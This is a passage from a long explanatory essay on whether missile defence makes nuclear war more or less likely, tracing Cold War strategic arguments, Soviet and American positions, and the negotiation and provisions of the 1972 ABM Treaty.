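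Neither approach can be tested against actual nuclear wars. Davis acknowledged that nobody could validate his models by observation, and valued them mainly for making assumptions explicit. His criticism shows that the exact numbers deserve little trust, since no leader will attack at a 41 per cent chance of war but hold back at 39. Leaders might still respond to a large difference between striking first and striking second, especially if their military advisers kept pointing it out.

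### Submarines, uncertainty and untested shields

The argument also depends on a first strike destroying most of the other side's weapons, which submarines at sea make very difficult. Chrzanowski estimated that, even after the arms reductions then under negotiation, the United States could retaliate with about 2,500 weapons that worked and got through Soviet defences. He assumed a surprise attack in which the United States did not launch its silo missiles in time. The estimate may be too high because it counted 132 B-2 bombers, a number he already doubted the Air Force would get. On the curve in the worked example, 2,500 warheads would destroy practically everything. Even on Canavan's slower curve, stopping 100 of them would reduce the damage by less than one percentage point.

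In the case of the United States, the strongest objection to the argument is probably that the Moscow systems were far too small to make a difference to retaliation by American submarines. But submarines protect a country only while they stay hidden and their missiles work. Chrzanowski warned that a Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines, or a fault that affected the whole fleet, would bring the United States much closer to having what some people considered too small a force. Submarines also offered less protection to a country with few of them, such as Britain.

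Canavan identified another restraint, which is that a country may not get the chance to go first. In his model, chance decides which side can strike first in a crisis. In one case without missile defences, each side's loss is 0.33 if it goes first, 0.74 if it goes second and 0.38 if it avoids the conflict altogether. Staying out carries a loss because in this model, unlike Kent's, a government loses something by not harming its enemy. Going first is therefore slightly better than staying out, but a government with an even chance of going first can expect a loss of about 0.54, so it stays out. Neither side has an incentive to fight as long as each has between a 12 and an 88 per cent chance of going first.

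A missile defence could weaken this restraint by lowering the cost of striking first. If that cost fell from 0.33 to 0.10 and nothing else changed, the safe range in Canavan's formula would shrink to between 44 and 56 per cent. A government that thought it had even a modest advantage in speed or warning might then risk a first strike.

A leader might also distrust a defence that had never faced a realistic attack, since relying on it would mean staking the whole country on its first use. In the worked example, a leader who gives the 150-warhead defence a 50 per cent chance of failing completely would discount about half of its effect. The expected damage from going first rises from 0.39 to 0.63, and the break-even chance of an enemy attack rises from 40 to 63 per cent.

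But the other side cannot see these doubts. If its planners follow Colonel Wood's advice and assume the defence works, they will fear a first strike more than the owner is tempted to launch one, and could fear it even if the owner has no confidence in the defence.

The argument is usually made about two nuclear powers, and some American analysts think this makes it out of date. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that any two of three equally strong nuclear powers could together gain first-strike superiority over the third. He therefore wants the United States to give up mutual vulnerability and build missile defences. But a defence large enough to protect the United States from two major powers at once would be even more effective against either one alone, so each would have more reason to fear an American first strike.

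### Could AI make the danger greater?

*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 blog post by pimpale, argues that AI could make both first strikes and missile defences good enough to break nuclear deterrence. AI would speed up military research and make satellites and interceptors much cheaper. By the mid-2030s, the United States or China might then be able to find the other's submarines, destroy most of its weapons in a surprise attack and intercept the rest. The post considers missile defence essential to this plan because some weapons would always survive the first strike. By its count, the United States has 44 interceptors today, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, which would stop about 24 warheads if each attacked a different one. The attacker would need thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, which the post estimates a country could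 field two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The post also cautions that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually much easier than building a defence, and that a threatened country could add weapons, disperse its mobile missiles or keep more submarines at sea. AI would also have to wait for the results of physical tests. Even a defence that stopped 95 per cent of 200 surviving warheads would let ten through, and the attacker could not rehearse the attack.

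## What is the case that missile defence makes war less likely?

For most of the 1960s, Soviet officials saw nothing dangerous in defending a country against missiles. The CIA recorded that in June 1964 Soviet delegates told American negotiators that their government was firmly committed to missile defence and that "the defense can catch up with the offense". Soviet spending was consistent with that commitment. *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, a 1967 report by American agencies, estimated that the Soviet Union spent about as much on strategic defence as on strategic attack.

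### What Soviet officers told each other

The frankest Soviet writing on missile defence appeared in a top-secret edition of *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's journal, which only the most senior commanders received. The CIA obtained two articles from the first issue of 1962. Helms (1962) circulated one of them, by Colonel-General I. Podgornyy, in *Preliminary Comments on an Article from the TOP SECRET Version of Military Thought*. Podgornyy called missile defence "one of the most important conditions" for fighting a modern war successfully, but he did not address whether it made war more or less likely.

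Podgornyy expected the United States to open with a massive surprise attack, aimed mainly at Soviet missiles but also at cities, industry and government. He therefore thought the defence had to withstand the first blow. He wanted a single national plan that began with the most important areas and gave each area at least as many firing complexes as there were targets likely to arrive at once. The A-35 had eight complexes, which met that standard for an attack of eight targets. Podgornyy expected the Americans to have 860 intercontinental missile launchers by 1965.

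One passage by Podgornyy supports the critics of missile defence. He wrote that Soviet forces could disrupt an enemy strike by destroying missiles on their launch sites as well as in flight. He regarded attack and interception as two parts of the same job, the combination that American strategists feared. US intelligence agencies came to a similar view in 1983. According to Podvig (2013), they doubted that Soviet leaders would trust their defences against a full attack, but expected the leaders to see "considerable value" in using those defences against a weakened retaliation.

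The other article, Savko and Maksimov's *The Organization of Antimissile Defense* (1961), was about protecting nuclear forces. The two colonels argued that missile defence was still needed, despite its "obviously enormous cost", even with missiles buried and dispersed and bombers kept in the air. They expected the United States to defend its missile and bomber bases first, but the Soviet government chose to start with Moscow.

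Both articles carry a note that they draw on foreign sources, so some of the reasoning may be American, but Podgornyy's account of the directions from which missiles would approach the Soviet Union is clearly his own.

### Talensky's public argument

Major General Nikolai Talensky made the case publicly in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* in October 1964. He argued that an interceptor threatens only a country that means to attack, because it does nothing until somebody launches a missile. He also argued that a defence lets a country depend on its own efforts rather than on its enemy's goodwill, as it must if it relies on deterrence alone. Talensky thought deterrence would be more stable if both sides had defences as well as missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made a similar argument in 1967.

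Talensky had not always believed this. He wrote in an earlier article that there was "no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack" and that a nuclear war would kill 500 to 600 million people, according to Time's *Russia Don't Shoot*.

His point about interceptors is true of a country that has only interceptors. A country that also has offensive missiles can fire them first and use its interceptors against the retaliation, as Podgornyy's article implied. The point about goodwill is harder to dismiss, because deterrence does require the enemy's leaders to remain sane, well informed and in control of their forces. But a defence has to be very good before a country can stop depending on them. The Soviet system could stop one or two modern missiles, so the Soviet Union still relied on American restraint.

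### Brennan and live Americans

The best-known American advocate was Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in New York State. "We should prefer live Americans to dead Russians," he wrote in 1969 (quoted in The Atlas Society's *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense*). In *For the ABM* (1969), he wanted both superpowers to build massive defences for their people.

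*Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) sets out the reasoning, which is both moral and political. The moral argument is that retaliation would kill millions of Soviet citizens who had no say in their leaders' decision to attack. The political argument is that Americans had created a Department of Defense to defend them. Brennan asked readers to imagine that each superpower let the other plant nuclear mines under its cities. This would deter war in much the same way as assured destruction, yet most citizens would revolt at the idea. He still wanted to keep deterrence, and supporters of his approach held that the United States should always be able to do about as much damage as it might suffer.

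Boylan and colleagues complained that supporters of assured destruction had never answered the moral argument directly. They assumed that deterrence would work, so nobody would have to carry out the threat. The complaint seems fair, but the moral argument concerns what a government should do if deterrence fails. A defence could be the more decent policy and still make war more likely.

### Saving lives if deterrence fails

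Brennan used McNamara's estimates, which put American deaths at 120 million in certain hypothetical wars in the mid-1970s if the country had no missile defence. A system costing $10–20 billion would cut deaths to between 10 and 40 million, and Brennan thought the economy might then recover within five to ten years. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, replied that real leaders would consider even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities a catastrophic blunder, and ten "a disaster beyond history".

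Bundy was describing what deters a leader, while Brennan was describing what happens to everyone else if deterrence fails. A simple way to consider both is to multiply the number of deaths in a war by the chance of that war. By this measure, a defence that cuts deaths to a third is worth having unless it makes war more than three times as likely.

| Estimate | Deaths without a defence | Deaths with a defence | Increase in the chance of war that would cancel the benefit |
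|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan, best case | 120 million | 10 million | 12 times |
| Brennan, worst case | 120 million | 40 million | 3 times |
| McNamara, no Soviet response | 100 million | 15 million | 6.7 times |
| McNamara, Soviet Union adds missiles | 100 million | 90 million | 1.1 times |

The strength of this case depends on whether the other side adds weapons in response to the defence. Brennan's figures assume an attack of the same strength with or without it. If he was right, the first-strike argument would have to be very strong to outweigh the lives saved, but if the other side would add weapons, as McNamara expected, even a small increase in the danger of war would outweigh them. Colonel Wood's 1969 calculations for a large Soviet defence gave results close to McNamara's more pessimistic case.

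### Accidents and small attacks

A defence too weak to affect a full attack might still stop a missile launched by mistake, or the few that a minor nuclear power could fire. This could prevent a war as well as save a city, because a government that has just lost a city may retaliate before it learns what happened. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted their Safeguard system partly for this purpose, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. In 1966 McNamara estimated that a Chinese attack in the 1970s might cause 6 to 12 million American casualties, and that a defence costing about $11 billion could reduce them to 2 million or fewer.

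Critics said that accidents were too unlikely to justify the cost. That objection is reasonable but not decisive, since nobody could measure the probability. The first-strike objection is also weaker against the argument about accidents than against the others, because a defence that can stop only a few warheads barely changes the retaliation a major power must expect.

The Moscow systems were badly suited to defending against an accidental launch. Such a launch would come without warning, so the defence would have to be constantly ready, which Podgornyy had listed among the basic requirements of a missile defence. Yet the A-35M's crews kept dummies on the launchers, and the A-135's nuclear charges are reportedly in storage. The systems also covered only the Moscow region, a small part of the country.

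### Making an attacker doubt success

A first strike has to destroy hundreds of targets within minutes. Holmes (1987), in *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, argued that without American defences Soviet planners could predict the result with near certainty. With defences, they could not know which warheads would get through. The attack might destroy the missiles but miss the command posts that could order bombers to retaliate. Holmes expected cautious officers to assume that the defence worked better than it did, and to advise against attacking.

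Holmes cited an estimate by the Marshall Institute, a Washington research organisation, that the Soviet Union would need 38,000 warheads to destroy 1,000 important military targets behind a defence that stopped 90 per cent. With 38 warheads aimed at each target, each with a one in ten chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁸, or 98 per cent. An attacker who accepted an even chance at each target would need only seven per target. The argument is that an attacker would want near certainty and so need the larger number, but a desperate leader might accept much less.

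Advocates of missile defence tended not to mention that doubt may also lead an officer to overestimate the other side's defence and ask for more warheads, as American officers did when they aimed scores of them at the outskirts of Moscow.

The Defense Science Board (1966), a panel advising the Pentagon, wanted to defend American cities to create a "balance of uncertainty". Soviet leaders would no longer be sure they could destroy the cities, and American leaders would be more willing to stand up to provocation. This argument is attractive to a country that has promised to protect allies, since a threat to fight a war for them is hard to believe if the war would destroy the country making the threat. But if a defence makes American leaders more willing to risk a nuclear war, it also gives Soviet leaders more reason to fear that the United States will start one.

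### Why silos are different from cities

The doubt Holmes described is most useful when the defence protects the weapons an attacker has to destroy. Suppose the two countries in the earlier worked example defend their silos instead of their cities, and this cuts the number of warheads lost to a first strike from 400 to 200. A country that strikes first would then be hit by 400 warheads in retaliation.

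| Type of defence | Damage from going first | Damage from going second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.13 |
| Cities: stops 150 warheads | 0.393 | 0.989 | 0.60 |
| Silos: saves 200 warheads | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.02 |

Defending silos removes nearly all of the temptation to strike first.

Silos are also easier to defend than cities. The interceptor can wait until the last moment, as in the Soviet Mozyr project. The defence also doesn't have to be perfect, because losing half its cities would be a catastrophe for a country, but it could still retaliate with half its missiles.

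The defender can gain a further advantage by hiding its missiles. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Barasch, Kerr and colleagues, 1981), a study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, proposed moving the new MX missiles among a larger number of silos. Suppose a country hides 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and one warhead is enough to destroy a silo. An attacker needs 1,000 warheads to destroy all the missiles. If the country then adds 100 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, it can defend only the occupied silos. The attacker does not know which silos those are, so it must aim a second warhead at each of the 1,000. Each interceptor therefore forces the attacker to add ten warheads, which reverses the economics that made city defence look hopeless.

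Brennan complained that Safeguard, by defending silos, would save missiles used to hold other people's lives hostage. Supporters of assured destruction could accept silo defence for that same reason. Brennan disliked it, but he still wanted the United States to deploy Safeguard as a first step.

The two kinds of defence overlap. Barasch and colleagues noted that the long-range layer of their system could also protect some cities, and a Soviet planner would have noticed this too. *A Case For Missile Defense* (1969) said that Sentinel, the thin American system that preceded Safeguard, was meant mainly for cities but worked better for missile forces. The MX was accurate enough to attack Soviet silos, so defending it would have preserved a weapon that Soviet leaders had good reason to fear. Short-range interceptors placed far from any city are the least ambiguous form of silo defence.

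In reply to the first-strike argument, Boylan and colleagues said that a country whose interceptors could blunt retaliation could also use them to protect its own missiles, and would then feel little pressure to fire first. That would be true if both sides had good defences and put them around their missiles, but the Soviet Union put its only working defence around Moscow.

### The defence of a capital

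Defending a capital protects the leaders who would order retaliation. This strengthens the country's deterrent, because an enemy can no longer hope to prevent retaliation by killing those leaders with a few warheads. Nixon's original plan for Safeguard included a site at Washington for this reason. But defending a capital also protects its large population, which weakens the other side's deterrent, as any city defence does.

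In Moscow's case the second effect was probably larger, at least in relation to the United States. The city had about 7 million of the Soviet Union's 240 million people in 1970, or 3 per cent. Even if Moscow had been perfectly defended, the United States could still have killed the 20 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population that McNamara considered sufficient for deterrence. The defence was a greater threat to Britain's deterrent, which Britain judged by whether it could destroy Moscow.

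The best case for the A-135 as a stabilising system is that it would have forced an enemy trying to kill the Soviet leadership with missiles like the Pershing II to fire dozens of them. The 1985 Soviet memorandum credited the unfinished system with being able to stop up to 35 Pershing IIs. Radar operators are less likely to mistake dozens of missiles for a false alarm.

This argument has two difficulties. The interceptors might have been unarmed when a surprise attack came. The system also protected the leaders who would decide on a Soviet first strike, and they might have been less careful if they believed they themselves would survive the retaliation.

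### Is there a safe way to a defended world?

Two complete defences would be stable, but the way there leads through the region of partial defences that Kent later called a sinkhole. Kent and DeValk concluded in 1986 that the superpowers could cross it without either having a great incentive to attack, under these conditions:

- Both sides add defences to their existing missile forces instead of replacing those forces.
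- The defences themselves are highly survivable, so an attacker cannot destroy them first.
- The two sides stop deploying weapons that can destroy silos and other hardened targets, or else protect their own offensive forces against them.

The finding covered only ballistic missiles, so a country could complete the passage and still be open to attack by bombers.

The worked example shows why the third condition matters so much. The gap is widest when a defence can stop exactly as many warheads as would survive a first strike. A country that strikes second is then hit by as many warheads as its own first strike would have destroyed.

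| Warheads lost to a first strike, out of 600 | Gap with no defence | Largest gap on the way to a full defence |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.63 |
| 20 | Under 0.001 | 0.18 |

By this measure, both sides would have to make almost all their weapons safe before building large defences. The requirement is less strict if damage levels off more slowly. On Canavan's curve, the largest gap with 100 vulnerable warheads is about 0.10.

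The superpowers were far from meeting these conditions. Holmes counted 5,240 Soviet warheads in 1986 that could quickly destroy hardened targets, and 970 American ones. The A-135 depended on a single radar, so it was not survivable. Holmes listed similar requirements, including defences of comparable quality on both sides and cuts in offensive weapons. He thought that defences would help in a crisis even if some of these requirements were not met, but the sinkhole suggests otherwise.

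Joint control would be another way to make the transition to missile defence safely, since neither side could use a shared defence to cover its own attack. In June 1992 Presidents Boris Yeltsin and George Bush agreed to work towards a joint system. Savelyev (1992), in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, saw the ABM Treaty as a formidable obstacle to the plan.

### The argument today

American advocates now start from the rise of China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the idea that missile defences are destabilising as a dated Cold War notion, and wants the United States to defend itself against Russia and China as well as smaller powers. Peters, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reaches the same conclusion from his argument about three nuclear powers. Savelyev (2023), a Russian scholar, agrees with part of that argument, holding in *Nuclear Deterrence,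 Strategic Stability, Missile Defence* that the concept of strategic stability applies only to relations between Russia and the United States and fails among several powers.

The most original argument is that missile defence could deter small attacks by large powers. An enemy losing a regional war might fire a few nuclear missiles at the United States to frighten it into a settlement. Peters argues that a good defence would force the enemy to launch dozens or hundreds to have the same effect. American leaders would almost certainly respond to an attack that large with overwhelming force, so the enemy would probably not fire at all.

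This is plausible, but missile defence also raises the risk of a much larger attack if deterrence fails. An attacker that wants to land three warheads as a warning, and expects the defence to stop 90 per cent, has to fire 30. If the defence stops only half of them, the intended warning becomes a major attack, with 15 warheads exploding on American territory.

Peters accepts that the first-strike argument may work in theory but says there is no evidence for it. He points out that the United States could have carried out a devastating first strike on the Soviet Union during the first 15 years of the Cold War and did not. This is good evidence that an advantage alone does not make a country attack, but much weaker evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis if they already expected war, or what the weaker side might do out of fear.

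He also argues that Russia and China have never accepted mutual vulnerability, and quotes a CIA judgement from the 1980s that Soviet leaders had never subscribed to such ideas. Such judgements need some caution because, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Team B, a panel formed in 1976 that took an alarming view of Soviet aims, had influenced American estimates of Soviet intentions. Podgornyy's much older article does confirm that Soviet officers prepared to fight a nuclear war as well as to deter one. But a government that rejects vulnerability for itself can still be alarmed when its enemy does the same.

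Critics answer that American missile defences alarm Russia and China. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, reports that planners in both countries appear to fear an American attack in which precise conventional weapons would disable most of their nuclear forces and missile defences would intercept the surviving missiles. The commission does not think that Russia's improvements to its defences around Moscow seriously threaten the American deterrent, but it finds that uncertainty about future defences influences how many weapons Russia, China, Britain and France think they need.

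In essays published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023), Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, suggests that China limit its nuclear stockpile in exchange for US limits on strategic forces, including missile defences. American policymakers worry that China is expanding its arsenal for reasons that have little to do with missile defence. If they are right, China would want more than limits on interceptors in return for limiting its stockpile.

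## Why did the two governments limit missile defence in 1972?

In 1964 Soviet delegates were still telling the Americans that defence could catch up with offence. Less than eight years later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that banned nationwide missile defence. Most of the evidence for this change comes from British and American notes of what Soviet officials said, often during negotiations.

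### Kosygin in London

On 21 January 1967 President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposing talks to curb the strategic arms race, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the correspondence. Kosygin had still not replied when he visited London in February, where the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt to missile defences before things went too far.

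Kosygin said that his government had taken no final decision, then criticised the question. To him, Johnson and McNamara seemed to be asking why anyone should build defences when offensive weapons were cheaper. Any child knew that, he said, but what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way"? He said that mankind could live in peace if all countries could perfect their defences. His wording may not be exact, because the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) consists of notes that an American official, Seymour Weiss, took from a British record, which a diplomat let him read but not keep.

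In the same conversation Kosygin conceded much of McNamara's case. He fully understood that one side's defences stimulated the other to build new offensive weapons, and he said that defences were very costly and that he did not want to develop them. But he expected any money saved on defences to be spent on offensive weapons. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, replied that this would not happen in Britain, which did little to address Kosygin's point about the superpowers.

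McNamara expected the two sides to build more offensive weapons if they built missile defences. Kosygin expected this to happen if they did not build defences, so an agreement covering only defences would have seemed pointless to him. He repeated this objection throughout the year.

Western diplomats in Moscow believed that Kosygin was still undecided about Johnson's letter when he left for London, as Anderson reported for the *New York Times*. On 27 February Kosygin replied that his government was prepared to continue exchanging views.

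### The lunch at Glassboro

Johnson and Kosygin met on 23 and 25 June 1967 at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson brought McNamara, who argued over lunch that both countries should limit defensive and offensive weapons together. The National Security Archive quotes McNamara as describing the arms race that month as an "insane road" that both countries were following. The Archive dates his lunch talk to 25 June, but the digest of the discussions in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* dates it to 23 June.

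Kosygin was not persuaded. He said that offensive weapons caused far more world tension than missile defences did. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper, and he accused the Americans of a commercial approach. He kept objecting that they wanted to limit only defences, even after McNamara and Johnson had both told him otherwise.

On the second day Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin would not give a date. He offered to bring a delegation of experts from Moscow if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam war continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

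The setting may have been part of the trouble. In an August letter (National Security Archive, 1967), an American in Moscow, evidently Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson, described a conversation with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington. Dobrynin thought Johnson should have had McNamara speak to Kosygin privately, because the large audience had inhibited him. The lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished.

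Dobrynin indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length. He said opponents of an agreement could produce technical arguments that a diplomat was unable to dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military. If he was right, McNamara had been trying to convince a man who could not settle the matter alone.

### McNamara's speech of September 1967

Three months later there was still no date for talks, and Congress and the Joint Chiefs were pressing McNamara to build a defence. He gave in on 18 September and announced in San Francisco that the United States would build one, although he spent most of the speech explaining why missile defences were self-defeating.

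McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) began from the American capacity for assured destruction. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 of them, averaging over a megaton each, could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. By these figures, a Soviet defence would have had to stop more than 1,800 weapons to keep the damage below that level, and the A-35 ended up with 64 launchers.

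He then publicly repeated his case against a heavy American defence, calling the expected Soviet response part of an "action-reaction phenomenon". A transcript from the U.S. Department of Defense (1967) shows that he still announced the thin defence against China, but insisted that an agreement with the Soviet Union was no less urgent. The system, later called Sentinel, would cost about $5 billion over five years.

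McNamara warned in the speech that "pressures will develop to expand" the system into a heavy defence against the Soviet Union, as quoted in *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper comment. Coming from the US defence secretary, the warning would have given Soviet planners strong grounds for the same fear.

Others saw the Sentinel decision as a way to bring the Soviet Union into negotiations. A RAND expert quoted in Time's *The Missing Card* called it a diplomatic move, because the United States had been "missing a card". The Soviet government agreed to talks the following June, though this does not prove that Sentinel was the reason. According to another State Department *Editorial Note*, Kosygin accepted Johnson's proposal to announce the talks on 1 July 1968, the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. In August, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the eve of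 the announcement of formal talks and a summit, and the talks did not begin until Richard Nixon was president.

### Safeguard and the bargaining over sites

Nixon reshaped Sentinel into Safeguard, a plan for 12 sites with long-range and short-range nuclear interceptors. The first two, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, would protect Minuteman silos. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over funding for the system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote.

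The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. According to an account published by the National Security Archive (2000), the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that his country had built the first missile defence for the "humane" purpose of protecting people, but that the technology should now be curbed, halted and even reversed. He did not rule out a complete ban.

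Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger missed the change and thought the Soviet Union wanted a limited defence against countries such as China. Nixon wrote in the margin of one report, "This is what they will insist on." In April 1970 the US delegation offered to limit each side to defending its capital. According to the National Security Archive's history of the treaty, Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have strengthened their request to Congress for more Safeguard sites. Instead, the Soviet delegation showed interest and firmly endorsed the idea in August.

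This was awkward for the United States, which was building defences for missile fields and had none at Washington. Its delegation spent the next year trying to move away from its own proposal.

| Date | Proposed by | American sites | Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Washington | Moscow |
| August 1970 | United States | None | None |
| March 1971 | United States | Four missile fields | Moscow |
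| July 1971 | United States | Three missile fields | Moscow |
| August 1971 | United States | Two missile fields | Moscow |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |
| May 1972 | Both (the treaty) | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |

The American offers of July and August 1971 formally let each side choose between defending its capital and defending missile fields, but the Soviet Union was already committed to Moscow. When the Americans presented the four-to-one version, the Soviet delegate Pyotr Pleshakov, a radio industry official who later removed Kisunko, dominated the discussion with sharp but good-natured questions. The Soviet delegation thought the offer absurd.

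The American case for Safeguard, the US missile defence system, was also weak. In January 1971 Kissinger's staff reported that, against the worst Soviet threat expected in 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence, or 1 per cent of the force. Bell Laboratories, the chief contractor, had privately told the White House that the radars could not tell warheads from decoys. Kissinger admitted in August 1971 that he had "no military rationale" for the sites, but he had asked Congress for them and wanted to keep up the pressure on the Soviet Union. He could not explain how he had come to offer a deal limiting missile defence to the two capitals.

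The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, preferred a complete ban, which would have made American retaliation against Moscow easier and removed the worry about upgraded anti-aircraft missiles. His Soviet counterpart, Semenov, showed interest when Smith raised the idea informally in July 1971, but Kissinger thought it unworkable and the Joint Chiefs opposed it. In August Nixon told Smith to drop it, on the ground that it was incompatible with the two governments' announcement of 20 May, which had promised negotiations to limit missile defences alongside a freeze on offensive missiles.

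The last large dispute was over the size of the area each side could defend. Soviet missile fields held fewer launchers than American ones, so a defended area of a given size protected fewer Soviet missiles. In April 1972 the Soviet side proposed raising the permitted radius from 75 to 150 kilometres, which would quadruple the area. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

### What the United States wanted from the treaty

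*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office prepared around the time of the summit, gives unusually frank reasons for signing. According to the notes, Congress would not have funded all of Safeguard under any circumstances, but the Soviet Union might have built a comprehensive defence without a treaty. The notes called limits on that defence "critically important" to American missiles' ability to get through, and as important as protecting those missiles before launch.

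The United States also gave up little on offence. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs, so the United States could still increase the warheads on its Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100. Kissinger told Congress that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. In the short run, events were closer to Kosygin's 1967 prediction.

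### Why did Moscow change its mind?

The most direct evidence is for Soviet fear of a larger American defence. In his 1969 statement Semenov argued that even a thin defence was dangerous, because the other side could fear that it might "evolve into a system facilitating a first strike". American strategists had made almost the same argument, which the Soviet government had rejected two years earlier. In July 1971 he called the sites defending Minuteman missiles the "nucleus of an area defense system", because they could also protect other targets deep inside the United States.

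Soviet conduct matched what Semenov said. His delegation accepted a capitals-only agreement when the Americans offered one, and in November 1971 it proposed an explicit ban on defending national territory. His words alone would not prove his government's motives, since he was a negotiator with an obvious interest in stopping Safeguard.

The fear also had some basis. In a May 1969 memorandum, Kissinger advised Nixon that banning missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because a ban would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He was not recommending such a strike, but he thought the size of the expected retaliation would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis.

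Doubts about the A-35 must have made the decision easier. In August 1970 CIA analysts judged that the Soviets had cut back the Moscow system probably because they recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust it. American officials had already told NATO allies that the programme's irregular pace suggested a false start and technical trouble, according to *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967). These were outsiders' inferences, but they fit General Votintsev's account of the A-35's disappointing trials and the decision to stop at eight firing complexes.

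Yet the Soviet government kept pursuing missile defence. In June 1971, three weeks after the two sides announced what they would negotiate, it ordered the A-135 in a form much larger than the treaty would allow. Either the planners were hedging against failure in the talks or they did not expect the diplomats to accept such tight limits. The doubts explain why Moscow was willing to stop where it was, but not why it was so eager to stop the Americans.

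MIRVs were the main technical reason for those doubts, so the two explanations largely overlap. In 1973 the scholar W. W. Kulski thought that MIRVs and missile defences together had given Soviet leaders more reason to talk, according to *Pravda Told the Truth* (Tigay 2012), a thesis on missile defence in Soviet diplomacy and newspapers. But the Soviet Union was less determined to stop MIRVs. The Americans proposed banning their testing and deployment, with inspections. The Soviet Union wanted to ban their production and deployment without inspections, which the Americans considered impossible to verify. Soviet engineers had not yet tested MIRVs, so a ban on testing would have left only the United States with a proven design.

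The evidence on cost comes from Kosygin's remarks in London and at lunch with Johnson on 25 June 1967. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling Johnson that he had to present a three-year budget and could not satisfy everyone who came to him for money. But he knew about these budget pressures while he was still refusing to set a date for talks. He also expected the savings to go into offensive weapons, and his government went on to pay for two more defences of Moscow. Cost was probably a reason to avoid a race with the United States, but not to stop building altogether.

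It is harder to show that Soviet leaders had come to accept mutual vulnerability. In December 1971 Smith told Kissinger that the proposed ban on territorial defence was evidence that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". A few days earlier, however, his delegation had suggested that the Soviet side might be offering a broad promise to avoid the limits on radars and future weapons that the Americans wanted. Even a sincere promise would show only that Soviet leaders saw no way to escape vulnerability. Many of their officers still planned to limit the damage if war came.

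Tigay draws attention to the Soviet demand for equality. Soviet diplomats stressed it most, and the newspapers *Pravda* and *Izvestiia* praised the finished treaty for it. Tigay also finds that officials invoked a "Leninist foreign policy of peace" in private talks as well as in print, and takes this as a sign that ideology influenced policy. The phrase may only show that Soviet diplomats were used to speaking this way, especially when their superiors would read the transcript. Equality is the more convincing motive, because the Soviet delegation turned down every offer that gave the Americans more sites.

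Soviet officials disagreed among themselves. Savel'yev and Detinov, who both took part in Soviet arms control decisions, describe a Politburo commission known as the Big Five, which supervised the negotiations from 1969. The military was so suspicious that the two Soviet officials who met privately with the Americans to settle the wording secretly wore recording devices, so that officers could check that they had given nothing away. The leadership may never have needed to agree on a reason for the treaty, because officers who wanted to keep the Moscow system, economists worried about cost and diplomats worried about Safeguard could all support it.

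### What the treaty banned

*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972) begins with a general promise not to defend the national territory against ballistic missiles or "provide a base for such a defense". Without the second part, a country could legally prepare most of a nationwide system and then quickly add the rest, which is known as breakout. Most of the detailed rules each block one route to breakout.

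| Rule | Danger it guards against |
|---|---|
| Two defended areas, each with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors | A defence large enough to stop a major power's retaliation |
| The two areas at least 1,300 kilometres apart | Two local defences that merge into a regional one |
| Limits on the number and size of missile defence radars | A ready-made radar network waiting for interceptors |
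| New early-warning radars only on the country's edge, facing outwards | Warning radars that guide interceptors in the interior |
| No sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based systems | Defences that can move to new areas or cover the whole country |
| No launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, and no interceptors with several independently guided warheads | One hundred launchers that do the work of several hundred |
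| No missile defence role for anti-aircraft missiles and radars, and no tests of them in that role | A nationwide air defence that becomes a missile defence |
| No transfer to other countries or deployment abroad | A country that escapes the limits through its allies |

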